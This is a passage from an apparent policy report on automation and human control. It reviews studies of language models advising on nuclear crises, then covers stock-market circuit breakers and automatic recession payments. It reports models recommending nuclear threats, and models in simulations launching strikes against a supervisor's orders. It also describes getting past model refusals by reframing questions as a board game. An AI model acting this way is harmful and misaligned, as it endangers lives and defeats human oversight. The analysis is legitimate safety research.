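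### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Payne's 21 games are too few to measure how consistent a model's choices are. Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, asked models many more questions, though much simpler ones. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

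In one scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model can recommend avoiding escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. In a published example with the United States as the country and China as the enemy, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat.

Across the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these recommended threats. No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. These figures aren't directly comparable with Payne's far higher ones, because they count single answers and his count whole games with dozens of choices. If each choice carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in nearly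 half of games with 31 choices, roughly his average.

Models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited those doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect than changing the country. These sentences significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three models, by at most 8 percentage points, and significantly lowered it for none.

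A model's record on escalation is also a poor guide to its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight almost always advised countries against building their own nuclear weapons.

### Why an inconsistent adviser is dangerous

Models often answered the same question differently when asked again. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. Some disagreements were about details, such as whether to threaten conventional force or use it. But on 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

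An average does not show this. Two models could each recommend nuclear options in 10 percent of their answers. One might always do so in the same tenth of scenarios and never in the rest, so its users can find out which scenarios these are and decide whether they agree. The other might have a 10 percent chance of doing so in every scenario, so its users never know when to expect it. The table shows what happens when people ask the second kind of model the same question more than once.

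| Chance of a nuclear recommendation each time (illustrative) | Chance of at least one in five attempts | Chance that two officers asking once each get conflicting advice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 10% |
| 10% | 41% | 18% |
| 20% | 67% | 32% |

Inconsistent answers were a serious problem with DeepSeek: 78 percent of its nuclear recommendations came on prompts where it also gave non-nuclear answers. A president who receives one answer cannot tell whether the model would give the same one every time. An aide who wants a forceful option can keep asking until the model gives one, then present it as the machine's advice. Inconsistency also makes testing harder, because a model that answers sensibly in an exercise may answer the same question differently in a crisis.

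Asking a model the same question several times and showing all the answers would help, because conflicting recommendations could serve as a warning, as the mismatched screens did in June 1980. Agreement would prove much less, because answers from one model are not independent. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. A model that makes the same mistake every time is easier to study beforehand, but repeating the question will not expose the mistake.

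### Whether users can make models more cautious

Elbaum and Panter, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think the alarm about escalation is premature. They argue that governments will use language models whatever researchers recommend, and that people with no technical training can make the models much more cautious. To support the second claim, they partly repeated the 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, using its neutral opening scenario and a small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to be hard to restrain because it had little safety training.

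The researchers tried lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions. In one addition, they summarised research on escalation. In another, they asked the model to think about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others, and in a third, they asked it to consider ways to de-escalate. They ran ten simulations of each version and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

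| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | Not given | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to think about avoiding escalation more than halved the score, while just telling it about escalation had little effect. With the instruction to think about avoiding escalation, nuclear attacks also fell from an average of 0.08 per country in each simulation to zero. This drop is encouraging but rests on few cases, since the earlier average amounts to only about six attacks in the ten original simulations.

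The experiment is good evidence that users can influence whether a language model escalates, but it does less to show that using one in a crisis is safe. If 50 words of instructions can make a model more cautious, a different 50 can probably make it more aggressive, and the people writing them may be frightened or want a fight. The study also tested only one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 avoided escalation and lost to every rival. If a model kept losing in exercises, the government using it might well remove the cautious instructions.

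### How far the results reach

GPT-5.2's results varied greatly across Payne's tournament, the benchmark and a nine-model experiment in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through a long crisis | 1 game in 6 |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state through a shorter crisis | 8 games in 8 |
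| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one multiple-choice question | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a board game | Launch in 93% to 100% of answers |

Touchent's model advised a country that had nuclear weapons against one that had none. Launching guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality, and they said that the country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when its side was going to win anyway. The figures measure different things and the models ran on different settings, but a gap this large suggests that a test's design can matter more than the model. Nobody can tell from any one of these studies how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

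The game framing may be part of the reason. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear strikes. Models may therefore be more restrained when a question looks real. That would be only partly reassuring, because a military war game or planning exercise also looks like a game, and staff may learn to rephrase questions that a model refuses to answer.

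Rewarding victory probably matters as well. In Payne's games a state won by gaining territory, and in Touchent's by eliminating its opponent or controlling more of a resource. Deaths did not affect the score in either. People playing a board game under those rules might launch too, and nobody would conclude that they would do so in office. However, Wiener warned in 1960 against specifying an aim that leaves out something important, and a government could make that error as easily as a researcher. Payne defends his design by noting that the three models behaved very differently in the same settings. This shows that the settings did not determine every move, but they may still have pushed all three models towards escalation.

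The lists of options left out much of what sensible leaders do. Jensen and colleagues note that their model could not consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information. Payne's 30 options did not include checking whether a report was true. In a sample of escalation questions, Jensen's team let models reject all the listed options, and the models did so in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an option already on the list, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, so the omissions probably did not change the overall pattern much.

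It is also hard to say whether the models did worse than people would have. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games or answer the same questions. Payne compares his results with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but real leaders were not playing a game for points. The 2024 comparison with national-security experts is the best evidence that models are more aggressive than people, but it used older models and had no nuclear options.

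Developers have since replaced the models that Payne tested, as he expected. His study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models. Touchent's experiment tested some newer models, with mixed results. Asked in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90 percent of runs when that was the only way to win. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent of runs even when its side was already winning.

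Language also affected the launch rate. When Touchent asked in Japanese, the rate fell from 53 to 13 percent for Gemini and from 40 percent to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. He suggests that this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. But when he told Claude Sonnet to reason only in English, keeping the scenario and the language of the question the same, its launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent. Since an instruction that seems unrelated to war can have such a large effect, a government that slightly rewrote a model's instructions after testing it would have to test it again.

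None of these experiments included a person who could overrule the model. Payne writes that no one proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions, and advising is their likelier role. The danger then depends on how officials treat the advice, and automation bias gives some reason to worry that they will defer to it too readily. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models that could act in simulations launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning ability did not prevent this. If a real system gave a model that ability, a person's refusal would not be enough, and the weapons' controls would have to stop the model from acting without approval.

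## Automatic trading halts in stock markets

If share prices fall far enough, a machine stops everyone from trading, which gives people time to find out what is going on. Traders call these halts circuit breakers. Unlike a Patriot battery, which starts an action when it fires, a circuit breaker stops one. All the halts described here follow fixed rules, and none uses AI.

An automatic trading halt gives people more time to correct a mistake, whereas most delegation to machines leaves them less. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that brokers can use a halt to call their clients and get new instructions. It also gives the case against halts, which is that some investors can't sell when they need to and others may sell early because they expect a halt.

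American exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6 percent in a day. A presidential task force had argued that trading breaks down in such a crash anyway, so planned halts are better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". That phrase appears in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which also sets out the current rule. Falls of 7 percent and 13 percent each halt trading for 15 minutes if they occur before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

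### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in a report titled *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, had shrunk by 55 percent since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the report's summary and a New York Times article, names the company as Waddell & Reed.

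The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

Under the rule, high trading volume counted as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. At first, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and hold most positions only briefly. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and the price fell by 3 percent. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

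In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 percent rule, that volume required the sale of about 2,400 more contracts, although hardly any of the 27,000 had found a lasting buyer. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate on behalf of the exchange, said the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

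The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but it gave traders and their computers time to cancel old orders and enter new ones. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with the rally that followed. CME was assessing its own system, but slides from the SEC (2010) also date the rebound to the pause. The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though such low prices might soon have attracted buyers anyway.

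Individual shares fared worse. As prices fell, many trading firms' own systems stopped automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Meanwhile, orders to sell at any price kept arriving, including many that small investors had set up in advance to limit their losses. The usual buyers were gone, so some of these orders traded at "stub quotes", absurd prices that trading firms post only because they must quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

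The difference between the two kinds of pause probably explains much of this. The exchange stopped buyers and sellers together, so nobody could lose money while others were thinking. The firms' separate pauses removed many potential buyers but let the selling continue. The country's market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered, because the Dow fell about 9 percent and the threshold was 10 percent. A 10 percent fall would not have triggered it either, because the rule at the time did not allow that halt after 2:30 p.m.

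By about 3:00 most shares were back near their earlier prices. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40. A sale at 55 percent below the 2:40 price, for example, would not have been cancelled. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many more trades at very low prices stood.

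The power to cancel trades, meant for correcting errors afterwards, also gave buyers a reason to stay away during the crash, when they were most needed. Some firms told the regulators they had worried that a cancellation could undo one half of a pair of trades and leave them exposed on the other. CME Group asked for uniform standards, fixed in advance, for cancelling trades.

### What caused the crash

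In a survey that June, more than 80 percent of American advisers to small investors named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures exchange's detailed trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded in the same way as on the three previous days.

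This finding conflicts more with the popular explanation than with the regulators' account. The official report also says that these firms held small positions and traded large volumes, as they usually did. Ordinary trading can still spread a fall in prices when other buyers are scarce, so much of the dispute is about what counts as a cause.

The official figures only partly support blaming the big sale for the crash. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors other than short-term traders sold more than 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The program's sales of 35,000 contracts account for the whole difference. But the program then sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, while prices were rising. The market absorbed this faster selling because buyers had returned, so the size of the order alone can't explain the crash.

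Regulators later banned stub quotes, introduced halts for individual shares and lowered the triggers for market-wide halts to their present levels. They did not require a person to approve each large automated sale, so the seller still chose how much human judgement to use.

### China's four-day rule

In the summer of 2015, Shanghai's main share index fell by more than 40 percent. That September, Chinese authorities proposed a circuit breaker, as SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* recounts. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it rose or fell by 7 percent.

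The rule took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, and closed the market that afternoon. The index's fall reached 5 percent at about 1:13 p.m., triggering a halt, according to the CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). The 15-minute halt did not calm the market. When trading resumed, the index took only seven minutes to extend its fall to 7 percent, and trading volume rose to its highest of the day, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) says that the fall from 5 to 7 percent took about two minutes.

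On 7 January the rule closed the market less than half an hour after it opened. The first halt took up 15 of those minutes, so investors could trade for less than 15 minutes. Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* (2016) reported that the index was down 7.21 percent. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule from the next day.

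Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman for the commission as saying that the rule's "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", but that it was not the main reason for the slump. The commission had an obvious interest in playing down the harm its rule had done, but Chinese shares had been under pressure for several reasons for weeks. The article also reports that analysts thought the triggers were too low and too close together.

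Jackson (2016), in *China reverses course on circuit-breaker mechanism, highlighting continued financial policy uncertainty*, noted that the index dipped on 8 January and then rebounded to a gain of 2.04 percent. This fits the view that the circuit-breaker rule had been making matters worse, but one day's trading is weak evidence, and share prices often bounce after a steep fall anyway.

American exchanges had already had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow, about 4.5 percent, halted trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points within 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the triggers were too low. People also suspected that having two triggers so close together, with a full closure at the second, had added to the selling.

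### How an approaching halt can cause selling

A rule for halting trading can affect the prices that trigger it, because investors know in advance where the halt will come. If they fear that they will be unable to sell later, they may sell now and push prices towards the trigger. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

Suppose an investor's shares were worth 100 at yesterday's close and she needs cash by this evening. Selling now, in a falling market, costs her 1 compared with waiting for a calmer moment today. If the market closes before she sells, she has to borrow at short notice, which costs her 4. Whether she should sell now or wait depends on how likely a closure is.

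| Fall so far (illustrative) | Chance of closure if she waits | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of selling now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 0.20 | 1 | Wait |
| 5% | 20% | 0.80 | 1 | Wait |
| 6% | 50% | 2.00 | 1 | Sell |
| 6.5% | 75% | 3.00 | 1 | Sell |

One investor sells once the chance of the market closing passes 25 percent. Another, who would have to pay 6 to borrow if it closed, sells when prices have fallen 5 percent. The chance of closure is then 20 percent, and a 20 percent chance of losing 6 is worse than the certain loss of 1 from selling now. If enough investors like him sell, the fall reaches 6 percent and the first investor sells too, although neither has learned anything new about the companies whose shares they own.

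The example also suggests why a halt's design matters. If a trigger stops trading for only 15 minutes, waiting might cost her 0.1 instead of 4, and she has no reason to hurry even if a halt is certain. In China, a further fall of two percentage points after the first halt was enough to close the market until the next trading day, compared with 13 points in the United States.

The magnet effect is hard to test, because a market that has fallen by 5 percent may keep falling to 7 percent for other reasons. Much of the research concerns price limits, which stop a single security from trading beyond a set price. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus. One study it cites found that the prices of American Treasury bond futures tended to reverse near the limit, while another found a magnet effect in Korean shares. *The cooling-off effect of price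 limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites research on the Tehran exchange that found institutions contributed more to the effect than other investors did, which suggests that panic is not limited to inexperienced investors.

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used simulated traders and found that, with matching settings, price limits and circuit breakers prevented falls about equally well. But it warns that a halt tied to a whole index can set off a rush to sell, which critics say happened in China.

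There is little direct evidence from China, since the rule lasted four trading days and closed the market on two of them. At least one analysis of trading within those days found no magnet effect, contrary to the critics' view. The rush to sell after the first halt on 4 January, and brokers' accounts of clients trying to get out, suggest that some investors sold because of the rule, but they don't show how much of the fall it caused.

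SHINE's article suggests letting people keep trading after a circuit breaker is triggered, but only at the price that triggered it. A frightened investor could still sell if anyone was willing to buy at that price. In a panic there might be few such buyers, and she would be almost as stuck as she would be in a full halt.

### The four American halts of March 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was the first real test of the present American rule. The S&P 500 fell by 7 percent on four days in March 2020, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

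| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 8.0% | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.6% | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | Down 12.2% | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 9.8% | Down 5.2% |

The Working Group, which the exchanges and FINRA set up at the SEC's request, concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without doing harm. Every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Volatility also fell afterwards, but the group's report is inconsistent about how far. The group wrote in one place that volatility returned to the level of other turbulent days that spring, and in another that it returned to the level of January, before the turmoil.

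The group also found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. It pointed out that prices kept falling after each halt but the decline never reached 13 percent, and that on 11 March the index fell by just over 6 percent but did not reach 7. This is weak evidence about what happens just before a halt. On 16 March traders had only one second in which to hurry to sell. On 9 and 12 March the market opened after steep overnight falls in futures and hit the trigger within six minutes. Only 18 March, when prices fell for about two hours before the halt, was much of a test.

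The group was made up of exchanges and trading firms, so it was judging its own members' system. Other research is more mixed. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. It also found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened after trading resumed, as Investment Executive reported. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the trigger, which is consistent with a magnet effect.

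*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared changes in one group with changes in another over the same period, and found that the halts made prices more volatile and trading more expensive immediately after markets reopened. But the halts also increased trading, especially purchases of the worst-hit shares, and the paper concludes that they helped stabilise the market. These results come from four halts in ten days, so they are a poor guide to other kinds of crisis.

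The halts depended on people as well as machines. Each time a halt looked likely, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators. Shares stopped trading automatically, but staff in Chicago stopped the related futures by hand, about a minute later. Across the four days, roughly 4,400 futures contracts and options on them traded in those minutes. The Chicago exchange let all of those trades stand, while options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades.

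A halt also doesn't address the reason for the selling. It can't lend money to a firm that is running out of cash, as automatic central-bank lending is meant to do. Stopping trade for 15 minutes is also far easier than switching off AI that markets have come to rely on.

### What officials could withdraw and what they could not

Chinese officials did not prevent either closure, but they could decide whether the rule would apply the next morning. They left it in place after the first closure and suspended it late on the day of the second.

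This quick reversal was possible partly because the damage was public within minutes and the closure gave officials the rest of the day to discuss it. The commission could also suspend the rule without waiting for a legislature. It did not need to replace the rule, because the market had operated without it until the week before. The risk of going back was therefore familiar, whereas a country that switched off a missile-warning system would be unprotected.

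The commission's freedom to act alone also helped to create the problem. It had taken the rule from draft to operation in about four months, and the first full test with real investors closed the market. American exchanges took longer to change their rules after October 1997, adopting interim rules in January 1998 and new triggers in April, with the SEC's approval. That procedure gives outsiders more chance to object, but if the Chinese commission had followed it, the rule might have closed the market several more times.

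Suspending the rule could not undo the effects it had already had on investors. Those who had rushed to sell on 4 January had given up their shares at that day's prices, and those who had needed cash but could not sell had gone without it. By the second closure, shares had lost 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Hong Kong's market was down 7 percent. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the rule, so even a government willing to compensate investors would not have known whom to pay or how much.

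## Automatic spending in recessions

China's securities regulator could suspend its trading halts overnight, but officials generally cannot suspend an automatic rule on their own if it is written into law. The legislature has to pass another law to undo it.

Some public spending already rises automatically in recessions. When people lose their jobs, many claim unemployment benefits, and they pay less income tax. Economists call these arrangements automatic stabilisers because they support people's spending when the economy is weak. The Hamilton Project (2019), an American economic policy group, reports that they provide roughly half of the stabilising effect of American fiscal policy. The rest comes from tax cuts and spending that lawmakers approve at the time.

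Spending on unemployment benefits rises in a recession because more people qualify. An office checks each person's claim, and no one has to decide whether there is a recession. A legislature can also set a threshold for a national statistic in advance, so that payments begin when the statistic crosses it, even to people whose own circumstances have not changed. A misleading statistic could trigger payments to everyone, while a wrongly approved claim wastes only one person's benefit. Both arrangements follow fixed rules, and neither uses AI.

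### Sahm's proposal

In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed that the United States pay every adult a lump sum early in a recession. Payments would begin when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months was at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months. This trigger is now known as the Sahm rule.

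Averaging over three months smooths out random variation. Using the rise in unemployment instead of its level allows for slow changes in what counts as normal. The government publishes unemployment figures early in the following month, whereas figures for economic output arrive later and undergo larger revisions.

The first year's payments would total 0.7 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Parents would receive an extra half payment for each dependent child. If unemployment rose by another 2 percentage points within a year, the government would pay the same total again. Later payments would shrink as unemployment fell. For example, if unemployment had risen from 5 percent to a peak of 10 and then fallen to 9, the payment would be (9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2), or two-thirds of the first year's.

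Good evidence shows that such payments raise spending. In 2001 and 2008 the government sent tax rebates in an order set by the last digits of people's Social Security numbers, which are effectively random. Researchers could therefore compare people who had received the money with similar people who were still waiting. One study that Sahm cites estimated that households spent 50 to 90 percent of the 2008 payments within three months.

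### How much time a trigger would save

In *The Damage Done by Recessions and How to Respond*, Boushey and Nunn (2019) argue that a quick response is crucial to limiting a recession's lasting damage. Sahm reports that in 2008 the tax authority estimated it would need 60 days to program its systems once Congress had settled the details. Without advance preparation, it could not send payments between late January and mid-May because it was busy with tax returns. About 17 percent of the 20 million people receiving Social Security or veterans' benefits were eligible for a payment that year but did not get one.

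However, Sahm's trigger would have saved little time in 2008. Congress approved the rebates on 13 February, and most people received them between May and July. The trigger would not have been met until April, four months after the recession began. She estimates that her payments would have arrived only "somewhat sooner" than the rebates.

The larger difference would have come from 2009 on. That year her rule would have paid out another $100 billion, twice the tax credit Congress approved. Lawmakers then extended a temporary payroll tax cut in stages and let it expire when unemployment was still nearly 8 percent. Her rule would have kept paying until unemployment was within 2 points of its level at the first payment. The experience of 2008 is therefore a stronger case for committing to continued aid than for starting it sooner. Preparing the government's payment systems in advance would also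 be a simpler way to reduce some of the delays than making the payments automatic.

### The signal of July 2024

On 2 August 2024 the government announced that unemployment had reached 4.3 percent in July. The rate had been 4.0 percent in May and 4.1 percent in June, so the three-month average was about 4.13 percent. That was 0.53 percentage points above the previous year's lowest three-month average of 3.6 percent, just over the threshold.

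That day Sahm said she was not concerned that the United States was already in a recession. She said "this time really could be different" (Daniel 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*), and pointed to unusual changes in the labour force, including recent immigration. People who start looking for work count as unemployed until they find it, so the unemployment rate can rise even if nobody loses a job. *Three episodes of the Sahm rule triggered* (2024), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, also found that labour-force growth had contributed an unusually large share of the signal.

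This was only part of the explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found that almost two-thirds of the increase in unemployment over the preceding year came from people who had lost their jobs, mostly through temporary layoffs or jobs ending. About a third came from people entering or returning to the labour force. But employers were still adding jobs, layoffs were low, and output had grown at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the second quarter.

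By Monday, 5 August, financial markets were plunging. According to Anstey (2024), in *The U.S. is ‘uncomfortably close’ to a recession, says Sahm Rule creator*, Sahm said that the country was not in a recession but was "uncomfortably close" to one, and that it would be inappropriate for the Federal Reserve to act immediately. An automatic spending trigger leaves no room for a qualified answer like hers, because it either sends the money or does not.

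No recession followed. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, often identifies them long after they start, but more than two years later it has dated none to 2024. By June 2026 Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* had fallen to 0.07. The warning may still have had some basis, since the Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2024, which may have helped avert a recession.

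### How reliable the trigger is

The Congressional Research Service found that the rule gave a false positive in November 1976, although the website Convex Trade calls the 2024 signal the first. The rule also gave signals in 1959 and 1969 some months before recessions began. But it detected all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month. Recessions are far more common than nuclear attacks, so a recession alarm is much more likely to be true.

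This record somewhat overstates the rule's reliability, because Sahm designed it in 2019 knowing when the earlier recessions had happened. Since then it has detected one recession, in 2020, and given one false alarm. The Congressional Research Service notes that no theory explains why a rise of 0.5 points should mark a recession; the threshold reflects a pattern in a small number of cases.

The result can also depend on arithmetic that few voters would notice. investingLive's *Has the Sahm Rule been triggered?* reported that Bloomberg and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reached opposite answers for June 2024 because Bloomberg used rounded averages. Econbrowser's figure for July was slightly lower than the St. Louis bank's.

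| Month and calculation | Rise in points | Would payments start? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024, Bloomberg, rounded averages | 0.50 | Yes |
| June 2024, St. Louis bank | 0.43 | No |
| July 2024, St. Louis bank | 0.53 | Yes |
| July 2024, Econbrowser, to two decimal places | 0.49 | No |

A law could settle this by specifying the calculation, but it would also have to cover missing data. Sahm's indicator has no value for October 2025 because of the partial federal government shutdown. It stood at 0.43 in November, so the October value was missing when it was again somewhat unclear whether the indicator had reached its threshold.

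Lawmakers could choose a higher threshold. Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026) applies a 0.75-point threshold to Australia, which the country's central bank prefers. In the United States, that threshold would have prevented the false alarm of 2024, but it might have delayed payments in a real recession.

A more sensitive trigger can start the spending when there is no recession. Mint's *How to interpret the pain at the edge of America’s labour market* describes a version of Sahm's trigger based on unemployment among black Americans and people aged 16 to 24. Apart from the pandemic, it had signalled the past few recessions a month or two earlier than Sahm's. It crossed the recession threshold in August 2025, but more than a year later, none of the four measures in EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) indicated a recession.

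### What a false alarm would have cost

If Sahm's proposal had been law in 2024, the July reading would have required the government to pay households nearly $200 billion, or 0.7 percent of annual output of about $28 trillion. Sahm assumes that people spend about 70 percent of a lump sum within six months. On that assumption, households would have bought about $140 billion more in goods and services while the economy was still growing. Some of this spending would probably have pushed up prices. The government would also have had to borrow the money or raise taxes, although households would have benefited from the payments.

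A legislature could reasonably accept the large cost of an occasional mistaken payment in return for dependable help in real recessions. Sahm cites research showing that workers laid off when unemployment is above 8 percent lose the equivalent of 2.8 years' earnings, twice as much as those laid off when it is below 6 percent.

Stopping the payments would have been possible but difficult. Sahm doubted the signal on the day it appeared, but neither she nor the tax authority would have had the power to cancel the payments. Congress would have had to pass a new law, with either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. It would have had only weeks to do this, shortly before a presidential election, and the law would have cancelled a payment to every adult in the country.

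Members of Congress also could not have known that the alarm was false. They would have had to cancel the payments based on forecasts, and would have faced blame if a recession had then begun. Preparing the payment systems in advance would have made correction even harder, because the money would have gone out sooner, leaving less time to stop it. Once people had spent the money, the government could have recovered the cost only through later taxes or spending cuts.

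### What a later majority loses

Advance authorisation has democratic advantages. Lawmakers can debate who should receive money, how much and for how long before a crisis forces them to hurry. They vote in public, and anyone can read the rule and check the unemployment figures. Soviet leaders, by contrast, built Perimeter in secret.

The objection to automatic spending is that it lets lawmakers in one year make a decision that belongs to lawmakers in a later year. AEI, a conservative American think tank, describes bills in Congress that would have used the Sahm rule to start extended unemployment benefits. It presents them as part of an effort by the political left to automate expensive aid that used to depend on temporary laws. Sahm has been open about the aim, titling a 2021 newspaper article "Put the Money Printer on Autopilot".

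A later majority can repeal a law that triggers payments automatically in a recession, but the law changes what happens if nobody can agree. Without it, people who want payments have to win over both chambers and the president in every recession. Once it is in force, people who oppose payments need that same agreement to stop them. A party that controls a single chamber can then keep the payments going, even if a new majority in the other chamber won its election by promising to spend less.

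The later legislature gives up the chance to judge whether a particular downturn needs this remedy. That judgement could have been valuable in 2024, but it is easy to overrate. Sahm points out that unemployment rose by similar amounts before the 2001 and 2008 recessions, although the subsequent rise was more than twice as large in the 2008 recession. Lawmakers voting at the start of each would also have had trouble telling them apart. If aid is not automatic, they may also withhold it for party advantage or withdraw it too early.

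Sahm offers a compromise in which Congress settles the size and design of the payments beforehand but votes on whether to send them when the trigger is met. This keeps the benefit of preparation and restores human judgement, but Congress might delay the payments or refuse to send them. It might also change the estimated cost. Congress's budget office would estimate the cost of a fully automatic scheme by averaging over the chances of a recession in the next ten years, while the estimate for a vote during a recession would include the full cost of the payments.

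### The automatic cuts of 1985

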